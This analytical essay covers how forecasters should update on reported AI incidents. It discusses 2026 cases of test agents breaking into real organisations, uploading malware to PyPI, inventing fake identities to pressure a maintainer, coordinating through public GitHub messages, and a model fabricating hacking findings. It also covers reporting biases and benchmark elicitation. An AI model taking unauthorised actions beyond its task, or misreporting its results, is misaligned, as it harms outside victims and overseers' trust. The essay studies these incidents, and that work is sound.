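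Incident reports rarely include a count of attempts, but two disclosures in the summer of 2026 did. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

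These figures work out to one run in 23,500 at Anthropic and one in 12 at AISI. The two totals count different things, so the rates don't show that agents behaved 2,000 times worse at AISI. Anthropic included every run in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that they could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. BTW Media also objects to calculating a failure rate from Anthropic's total, because the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date.

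Even AISI's one in 12 is an average over very different models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of its 43 (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of its 35, and the remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined. Ideally, a forecaster would count only runs in which a comparable model had both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave, but that number is much harder to find than the total.

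Many attempts can also produce an incident that nothing in testing suggested. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 test conversations but is nearly certain to appear in 90,000 real ones. The incident then reflects how much people use the model, which may be no more capable or dangerous than it was during testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) is an attempt to predict such cases by extrapolating from a sample of 100 to 1,000 test queries to the riskiest query among as many as 90,000.

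### Agents that copy one another

The formula assumes independent attempts, which cooperating agents don't make. Greenblatt describes how hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a malicious upload that one of them had devised, so the 700 did not each find a way in. For estimating how often a lone agent would find one, the attack looks more like a single success after a large, unknown number of attempts.

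A standard correction converts n correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two of them. Even if r is only 0.1, 700 agents are worth about 10 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they are worth two.

The same caution applies to AISI's count. AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions but says they "were not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left public messages on the software platform GitHub telling other agents how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. The 21% for Mythos 5 is therefore a shaky estimate of what the model would do in a run where earlier agents had left nothing behind.

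Benchmark designers try to prevent such contact. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a test of office work such as processing refunds and insurance claims. Thinkingbox resets the databases before every attempt, because success rates over repeated attempts become unreliable if one attempt can benefit from another.

Someone estimating damage should still count the copies. Once one agent has found a way in, hundreds can use it, and the victim has to deal with all of them.

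### Success in one try, in any try and in every try

Benchmarks with repeated attempts usually report one of three numbers, all described in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026). Pass@1 is the chance of success in a single try, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For one task with success rate p and independent tries, they equal p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k.

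The choice of measure can change which model looks best. *Bank-World* (2026) tested versions of Grok, Gemini and Claude Opus on 25 banking tasks, with eight tries at each. In one setting, Grok completed 20 of the tasks at least once, Gemini 19 and Opus 17. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight tries, while Grok did so on one task and Gemini on none.

An incident is comparable to a pass@k result where k, the number of tries, is unknown. Comparing it with a single-try score can therefore make it look like a leap in ability when it may only reflect more tries. Readers mostly see single-try scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only these scores, too often from a single run.

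Retrying has limits, though, and using a benchmark's average score in the formula hides them. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that anyone can download, succeeds on Thinkingbox in 51.7% of single tries. Over 20 tries, it completes 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time. If every task were equally hard for it, those figures would be close to 100% and 0%. So it always completes some tasks and may never complete others, and extra tries help only with those in between.

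An attempt also has no fixed size. For each attempt at The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An agent with that many tokens can abandon one approach and start another many times within a single attempt. Results were still improving when the agents reached the limit.

### When a rare success is enough

An attacker who can retry cheaply doesn't need a reliable model. If each try costs $10 and has a 1 in 100 chance of success, about 300 tries, costing $3,000, give a 95% chance of at least one success. At 1 in 10,000, the same 95% chance takes about 30,000 tries and $300,000, which could still be worthwhile against a rich target.

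This reasoning works best for attacks that someone can prepare in private, for example by searching their own copy of a program for flaws. Nobody sees the failures, and one success may work against everyone who uses the program. On a live network a failed try may alert the defenders. If each failure has a chance d of ending the attack, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

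because only a success or a discovery stops the attempts. With a 5% chance of discovery after each failure, a model that succeeds once in 100 tries gets in 17% of the time. One that succeeds in 30 tries out of 100 gets in 90% of the time. AISI points out that its range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Mythos Preview's three takeovers in ten say little about its chances against a well-guarded company.

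Reliability matters most in long jobs where mistakes do serious damage. An agent that gets through 99% of working days without a ruinous error has only an 8% chance of getting through a 250-day working year without one. The same compounding applies to long attacks. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model would need 96.3% reliability at each step to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in what a model can do.

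One success should therefore change forecasts about whether AI can do something at all much more than forecasts about whether it can do it reliably. One well-documented case would settle the forecast "An AI agent will break into a bank without human help by 2028." The forecast "An AI system will be able to run a small software company without human help by 2028" depends on reliability, so one impressive week at such a company should change it much less, especially if nobody knows how many other companies tried the same thing and gave up.

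### Rates over time

Often nobody can count the attempts, but anyone can count the years. A forecaster can then estimate how many events to expect per year. The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate λ. The forecaster doesn't know λ, and can express that uncertainty with a gamma distribution. It has two parameters, a shape a and an exposure b, and it treats the forecaster as someone who has already seen a events in b years. The expected rate is a / b. After y more events in E more years it becomes

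(a + y) / (b + E)

The gamma density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and the Poisson probability of y events in E years is proportional to λ^y × e^(−Eλ). Their product is proportional to λ^(a+y−1) × e^(−(b+E)λ), which is a gamma density with a + y in place of a and b + E in place of b.

Suppose two forecasters both expect 0.05 serious break-ins by AI agents a year, or one every 20 years. The first is less sure of this rate and uses a shape of 0.5 and an exposure of 10 years, while the second uses a shape of 5 and an exposure of 100 years. If one break-in occurs within the next year, the first forecaster's rate rises to 1.5 / 11, or about 0.136, and the second's to 6 / 101, or about 0.059. The first now expects a break-in about every seven years and the second about every 17.

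One event multiplies the expected rate by (1 + 1/a) × b / (b + E). When the added exposure E is small compared with b, this is close to 1 + 1/a, so the size of the increase depends mainly on a, the number of earlier events, real or assumed, behind the estimate. One more event raises the expected rate by about 10% if a is 10, and roughly triples it if a is 0.5.

### How Fukushima changed the estimated risk of a meltdown

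Nuclear power has a longer record of rare accidents than AI. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, asked how much the disaster in Japan in March 2011 should have raised the estimated risk. They used a list of ten core meltdowns from 1959 to 2011, set against about 14,500 reactor-years. (One reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year.)

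Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, but Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted them as one accident. As with cooperating agents, this choice matters because the failures were not independent. One tsunami had disabled all three reactors. A French newspaper article of June 2011 counted the meltdowns separately, added Chernobyl, and calculated that Europe should expect 1.22 accidents in the next 30 years. The article called an accident a certainty, although an expected number of 1.22 means only about a 70% chance of at least one accident (1 − e^−1.22). If Fukushima counts once, the chance is 46%.

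Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared four models. The last two columns below convert their rates into the average time between meltdowns for the world's 433 reactors.

| Model | Increase in the estimated rate | Time between meltdowns before Fukushima | Time between meltdowns after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1.08 times | 3.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Gamma-Poisson | 1.08 times | 5.7 years | 5.3 years |
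| Rate with a time trend | 3.3 times | 238 years | 72 years |
| Recent years weighted more | 44 times | 52 years | 1.2 years |

In the constant-rate model, Fukushima is simply the tenth accident. The gamma-Poisson model adds a prior from a US engineering study, equivalent to one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, but this hardly changes the size of the update. Both models treat an experimental reactor from 1959 as equivalent to a modern one. Under the third model, which allows for progress in safety, the risk had been falling by about 11% a year, so an accident in 2011 was much more surprising.

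The fourth model reduces the weight of all past experience by about 19% a year. By the end of 2010, the nine earlier accidents together counted for about a fortieth of a new one, so a single new accident had a very large effect. The abstract reports a tenfold increase, but the paper's results show a 44-fold one.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer this last model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that the accidents were independent. They also defend the large increase by pointing out that researchers had known since the 1980s that waves above ten metres had struck the area, but the operator and a regulator under the industry's influence had ignored this. Other plants might have the same weakness. This is a good reason for a larger update than 8%, but it comes from investigating the cause of the accident, and none of the four models includes that information. The last model's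 rate is also hard to believe, because it implies a meltdown every 14 months, about twice as often as in the 1960s.

The factor thus depends mostly on how quickly old experience stops being relevant. AI systems change much faster than reactors, so a constant rate is an even worse assumption for them. But a forecaster who discards everything more than a year old will have almost no data left and will overreact to whatever happens next.

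### First of its kind, or one more automated attack?

To use any of these methods, a forecaster has to decide which past events are of the same kind as the new one. Statisticians call this set the reference class, and the choice can greatly affect the estimate. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) classifies accidents by the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. It puts the chance of at least one accident in a random five-year period at 14% for level 7, the level of Chernobyl and Fukushima, and at 67% for level 4 or above. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque observe that a broad class supplies more data but reveals less about the worst accidents.

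The attack on Hugging Face fits into several classes. If it is counted as the first of its kind, the forecaster with a shape of 0.5 should almost triple the expected rate. If it is counted as an example of what the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, and there were five earlier cases, the rate would rise by about a fifth. If it is counted as one more automated attack on a company, among the thousands that security teams deal with, the rate would hardly change.

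Any event is the first of its kind if described in enough detail. No group of 700 agents had ever attacked a platform for sharing AI models, but nobody was forecasting that specific event. The safest course is to choose the class of events in advance, by writing down what the forecast covers. If it is too late for that, a forecaster can calculate the update for two or three reasonable classes and check whether the difference would affect any decision.

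It also helps to estimate how often events happen from a broad class of events, and how bad they are from a narrower one. Going by the nuclear figures, about one in seven accidents at level 4 or above reached level 7. For AI, one could estimate how often agents attack outsiders during tests, and separately what share of those attacks involve large groups. The attack on Hugging Face should change the second estimate much more than the first, which is already based on several events.

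The count of earlier cases can change after the event. When OpenAI came forward on 21 July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face looked like the first of its kind. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who treated the attack as unprecedented in July was counting only the incidents that someone had already noticed and made public.

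## Which incidents become known

During a hacking test in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The malware stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the malware sent that company's credentials back to Claude. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package, but apparently nobody connected it with an AI model until Anthropic searched its old test transcripts in late July, and without that search forecasters could not have counted it as an AI incident.

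### From event to database entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an event and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives, and get the record to a person who will report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit that database's definition of an incident. In the PyPI case, people detected the malware but did not recognise AI as the cause.

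The losses from each filter multiply. An event with a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters has a 53% chance of passing them all, while an event with a 50% chance at each has a 1.6% chance. If both kinds of event happen equally often, the first kind will appear in the database 34 times as often as the second.

Incidents are most likely to become known when they are sudden, dramatic and novel, especially if AI is obviously involved and the victim is an English speaker with the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and forces its maker to respond. The opposite extreme is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without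 anyone having identified the problem.

Detection depends heavily on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services that run generative AI, in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents after automated monitors missed them. New laws won't necessarily help forecasters learn about the incidents that are detected. The European Union and California require companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, but neither requires the authorities to publish the individual reports.

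AI-enabled cyberattacks go uncounted mainly because attackers don't disclose which tools they used, so the attacks aren't attributed to AI. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled breaches of large financial firms had increased between the year to October 2024 and the year after. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second. In a much larger collection of breaches from the telecoms company Verizon, the count fell from 117 to 50 for large financial firms but rose from 927 to 1,300 for the whole financial sector. The fall probably came from changes in who contributed data, and no source recorded how much AI the attackers had used. They concluded that the trend could not be classified.

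### Databases built on news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely mainly on news articles. Volunteers send the AI Incident Database articles, mostly ones they happened to read, and human editors group them into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions. The OECD's monitor takes clusters of articles from a news-tracking service and uses language models to sort them. It held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards. Because it processes articles in four-day windows, it can count an incident twice if the story returns to the news months later, for example when a lawsuit begins.

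These methods can produce very different counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor gave 77 matches, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database gave 12 matches, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because two of the entries summarised large numbers of conversations or chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's figures on its users that about four million such conversations had taken place.

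Combined databases keep these differences. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Any pattern in the combined set therefore largely reflects what the OECD's software picks up from the news.

Database summaries can also introduce errors. One entry in the monitor, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), has an AI-generated summary in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all "escaped controlled environments" and attacked outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". Only OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. A forecaster who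 relied on the summary would conclude that Meta's and Anthropic's models had also broken out of a sealed test.

Even a more careful catalogue depends on what people choose to publish. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for *The Agent Incident Registry*, merged duplicates by hand and ended up with 487 records. They separated actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, but in only five of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports. The overall share with real harm, 38%, therefore depends mostly on how many demonstrations and vulnerability reports researchers have published. The largest single source was one independent security researcher's website. Kumar and colleagues also note that people seldom report safeguards that worked,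 so nobody can use the registry to calculate how often agents fail.

Epidemiologists have a method for estimating how many cases everyone has missed, called capture–recapture. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ events, and m of the events appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

because the second search should find about the same fraction of all events as it finds of the first search's events. Two lists with 60 and 40 incidents and 20 in common would imply a total of 120, of which 40 are on neither list. But incident databases aren't independent. They read much the same news, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. An event that no journalist heard about will be missing from both. Kumar and colleagues rule out this use of their duplicates for the same reason.

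### Searching where users post

Many incidents that are evidence of what AI agents are inclined to do are too technical, or do too little damage, to make the news. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for such incidents. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers didn't intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an order to stop.

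Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI together with either scheming or a shocked reaction and included a picture or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model then read the screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Of these posts, 895 scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. The researchers had checked the scoring on 52 posts, where the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

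Most of the 698 incidents are modest evidence, with 516 scoring exactly 5, one scoring 8 and none scoring 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and published a blog post attacking the maintainer after he rejected it. The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the 698, so the search found a class of events that the news misses.

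The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. If the second increase measures growing interest in the subject, about a threefold rise in incidents remains after accounting for it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues are right not to attribute the rest to worse behaviour. Several new agents came out during those months, so people were probably giving agents far more work, though nobody knows how much more. Users may also have become better at documenting what went wrong.

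The method relies on what people choose to post on X instead of what journalists choose to report. These people are disproportionately technical and post what strikes them as dramatic. Many professional programmers can't share transcripts from work, and some screenshots may be fake. The study is good evidence that agents sometimes deceive users outside the laboratory, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

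### What selection does to the likelihood ratio

This distorted record is still useful, because a forecaster can learn as much from a report of a real event when most such events go unreported as when all of them are known.

Suppose a certain kind of break-in by an AI agent has a 0.9 probability of happening within a year if models are capable of it unaided, and a 0.3 probability if they still need a skilled person's hidden help. The likelihood ratio is 3. If people report 80% of such events in both cases, the probability of a report is 0.72 if models are capable and 0.24 if they aren't, so the ratio is still 3. It would be 3 even if people reported only 8% of them, because the reporting rate cancels.

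False reports don't cancel. Suppose that whenever no such break-in occurs, there is a 30% chance that someone reports a lesser event as if it were one. Then

P(report | capable) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

P(report | not capable) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

and the ratio falls to about 1.7. A forecaster who began at 20% should now go to 29% instead of 43%. Most of the false reports come from the world in which models aren't capable, since it has more years without a real event.

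| How reporting works | Chance of a report if capable | Chance if not capable | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People report every real event | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| They report 80% | 0.72 | 0.24 | 3.0 |
| They report 80%, with a 30% chance of a false report | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.7 |
| They report 40%, with a 30% chance of a false report | 0.39 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| They report 40% if models are capable and 80% if not | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.5 |

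Under-reporting does cause a problem in the last two rows, where real reports become scarcer but false ones don't, so any given report is more likely to be false. The reporting rate may also depend on how capable the agents are. More capable agents may be better at hiding what they did, in which case the most informative incidents are the least likely to become known.

Checking a report restores much of its value as evidence. If an independent investigation reduced the chance of a false report from 30% to 5%, the ratio in the third row would rise from 1.7 to 2.6. A forecaster therefore learns more from one confirmed case than from wide coverage of an unconfirmed one, because ten articles repeating one company's statement count as a single report.

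Reporting only the most striking of many events weakens the evidence much as false reporting does, even if the report is accurate. Suppose an intrusion picked at random has a 10% chance of looking like the work of an unaided AI if models are capable and a 2% chance if they aren't, because investigators sometimes misread the traces. Finding that a randomly picked intrusion looks this way is then 5 times as likely if models are capable. But if journalists hear about 50 intrusions and write about the one that looks most like an AI's work, the chance that at least one looks that way is 99.5% if models are capable and 64% if they aren't. An article about such an intrusion is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if models are capable.

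### Who gains from an incident report

Whether a report is inflated depends partly on who wrote it and what they stood to gain. AI companies have a motive to play down incidents, which are embarrassing and may bring lawsuits, but also a motive to exaggerate them, because incidents advertise how powerful their models are.

Both motives were present in November 2025, when Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic said that AI had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It also said that Claude had frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials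 that didn't work.

Some security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, were sceptical and criticised the report for leaving out technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders could have used to recognise the attack and check the story. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement. It had first written that the AI made "thousands of requests per second", but the AI made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

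The admission about invented findings is among the more credible parts of the report, since it makes Anthropic's product look worse. The 80–90% figure is among the weakest, because it depends on how one divides an espionage campaign into units of work. If people chose the targets and approved each important step, AI could have done nine-tenths of the work and still have been unable to run the campaign alone. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes a sensible middle position. It calls the disclosure "a genuinely significant development" but finds a breach of nine Mexican government agencies more representative. In that case, one person used AI tools heavily and directed every stage.

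In November 2025, a forecaster had good reason to believe that AI could greatly speed up an intrusion, but less reason to believe that it could carry one out unsupervised. The argument over GTG-1002 matters less now because models have since taken over whole simulated networks in AISI's tests without human help.

Companies can also stay silent. Google learned at the end of July 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, during a test by the evaluation firm Irregular. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt that the hacks did not require public disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Willison (2026) recounts that the public heard about the hacks only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had approached Google. Those reasons may be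 sound as a judgment about harm, but a forecaster can learn from a model guessing its way into a real company even if it does no damage.

Victims often have even less reason to disclose an incident. In Verizon's figures for the year to October 2025, about 96% of the reported security incidents at large financial firms were confirmed breaches. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that nearly every attack succeeds. Large financial firms must legally disclose breaches, but they probably deal with failed attacks internally, so near misses are missing from the record. A victim that does disclose an attack may prefer to say that the AI was unstoppable than to admit that it used a weak password.

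Security companies sell protection, so they can benefit commercially from frightening new threats. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's files and demands payment. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used a freely available OpenAI model to write its attack scripts as it ran. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website for checking suspicious files, and said from the start that it looked like a prototype, but many headlines were less careful. In early September, it emerged that researchers at New York University had built PromptLock for a study and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it.

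PromptLock is still evidence of AI capability, since it was a working demonstration that a free model could write the code for such an attack. But it was not evidence that criminals had begun to use AI this way, which is what most readers concluded from the news. A forecaster who had updated on both claims should have reversed only the second update.

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security, was more seriously flawed. It examined more than 2,800 ransomware attacks and attributed about 80% of them to groups that used AI. Beaumont objected that it had labelled almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence, and MIT withdrew the paper that autumn. Even with correct labels, the percentage would have revealed little about how much AI contributed to the attacks, because all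 of a gang's attacks would count even if it had only once asked a chatbot to polish an email.

The paper's withdrawal removes a reason to think that criminals rely on AI, but it isn't evidence that they avoid it. Someone who raised their estimate from 20% to 40% because of the paper should therefore return to 20%, not drop below it.

A similar doubt applies to a figure from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. CSIS points out that most of these attacks used familiar methods. The figure combines growth in attacks with growth in the share of attackers who use AI for anything, and that share would have risen almost regardless of how good the models were at hacking. Commercial interest alone doesn't make a claim false, however. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for AI agents,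 but they declare this conflict of interest, and their central warning, that nobody should read their counts as a measure of risk, is unlikely to help sales.

### More incidents or more searching after July 2026

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, similar disclosures followed for months. Willison created a label on his blog, "accidental-cyberattacks", to keep track of them. The dates of the events suggest that AI agents had not suddenly become much more dangerous, although the news could have given that impression.

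| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic's review of old tests |
| AISI's test agents target outsiders | 25–28 July | 5 August | AISI's own report |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, a software registry | May | September | Outside researchers |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | September | A newspaper's enquiry |
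| OpenAI agents edit test pages on Wikipedia | From 12 May | October | A search by the Wikimedia Foundation |

Only the case at AISI began after OpenAI's announcement. The others had begun earlier and were found only when someone looked for them, which was sometimes easy. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three of the incidents it first disclosed, which had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two victims it had reached by the time it published had not detected the intrusions either.

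One search also led to others. Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's announcement, and on 27 July it notified Irregular, which had run the tests. By the end of the month Google knew about Gemini's hacks from May, which had also happened in Irregular's tests. If OpenAI had said nothing, Google might have found out much later. Staying silent also became harder as disclosures accumulated. In September, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a lapse.

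The order of disclosure also made one problem look like several. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Irregular, the breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were a single issue, and Irregular had told all four companies about it in late July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company had unintentionally left internet access available in some of its tests. The four stories should therefore count as roughly one piece of evidence about how well companies contain their models. They count for more as evidence about the models, because four companies' systems, trained separately, all broke into real targets when they had the chance.

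The behaviour was not new either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had compiled them for a report that came out in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. METR uses "incident" more broadly than most databases do, and 18 of the 44 come from its own tests of models' abilities. It chose these as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating in those tests. Two of the other cases came anonymously from companies, and the remaining 24 came from public documents.

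Twenty-one of those 24 came from documents Anthropic had published about its models, and three came from a blog post by OpenAI. Anthropic had described more cases in enough detail for METR to include them, so the difference does not show that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Comparing companies by their published incidents would penalise the ones that publish most.

METR notes that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on METR's list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or never caught.

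More searching can produce a false trend. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and the chance that each becomes public rises from 10% to 60% because companies start checking their logs. Reports will rise from one a month to six, on average, even though the agents haven't changed. The first thorough search also uncovers months of old cases at once, so the count may jump and then fall even if agents keep misbehaving at the same rate.

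Incidents may also have become more frequent that spring, as stronger models took on longer tasks. OpenAI dates the unauthorised communication among its agents to training runs that began in May and June, and three of the events in the table also began in May. But the companies have searched recent records more thoroughly than old ones, and agents were doing less in earlier years, so one would expect a cluster in May even if the rate per task had stayed the same.

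To measure a trend, a forecaster should date incidents by when they happened, divide the number of incidents by how much the agents were used, and compare periods that were searched equally well for incidents. Mengesha and colleagues use figures for self-driving vehicles in the United States to show how much adjusting for use can matter. Reported crashes nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 537 to 1,021, but the distance driven more than tripled, so crashes per million miles fell by about 40%. For AI agents, only the companies have the figures needed for this calculation.

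Anthropic's review applied one method to old and new test runs, so it came close to searching both equally well, but it found too few cases to show a trend. METR has proposed that all AI companies log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The disclosures since July should considerably raise a forecaster's estimate of how often agents were already attacking outsiders in the spring, but have much less effect on the estimate of how fast such attacks are increasing.

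## When tests understate or overstate what models can do

Benchmarks record failures as well as successes, so they avoid many of the problems with news reports. But a score can still be far from what a model can do. In 2024, researchers at Meta gave language models small programs with security flaws and asked for inputs that would exploit them. The scores were so low that the researchers thought the models unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. That June, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, raised the best score on one part of the test from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00, using a model that Meta had already tested.

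The improvement came from better elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through tools, prompts, computing budget and repeated tries. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model can do and what it can do with better elicitation. Nobody knows the best possible way to use a model, so an experiment can show that the gap is at least a certain size, but not that it has closed.

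### Tools and prompts

Meta's test gave the model a program's source code and accepted only an answer, with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand considered this unrealistically hard, because finding flaws normally takes repeated guessing and checking. Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's average scores on programs with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input spill into neighbouring memory.

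| | One try | Twenty tries |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Project Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |

More tries alone would not have closed the gap, because every success with Meta's prompt was a partial solution, and Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at about 0.50. Tools alone raised the single-try score of a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, only from 0.01 to 0.04. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. The original prompt never mentioned that the program contained a vulnerability, and adding one sentence that said so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 tries from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

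Some of the increase in scores came from a flaw in the test, not from elicitation. On a harder set of programs, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but models could crash many of those programs in an easy way that the designers had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw, that score fell to 0.55.

They still agreed with Meta that models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers, who must first decide where in a large system to look. Meta's test had understated how well models could exploit small programs, but even a perfect score would have overstated their usefulness to these researchers.

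### Computing budgets

Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, steps or hours. Until late 2025 this rarely mattered much, because agents tended to get stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models could make good use of token limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. On AISI's own set of hacking tasks, agents solved about another 8% when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run with the higher limit cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, so attackers could easily afford such runs.

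AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which is about 5.4 percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings. A model that scores low on a small budget can therefore still have a dangerous ability, although each further gain of the same size requires doubling the budget again.

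Small token budgets affect long tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a person would take, from thousands for one minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack on a corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks about two hours long with 2.5 million tokens, and on 14-hour tasks with 50 million.

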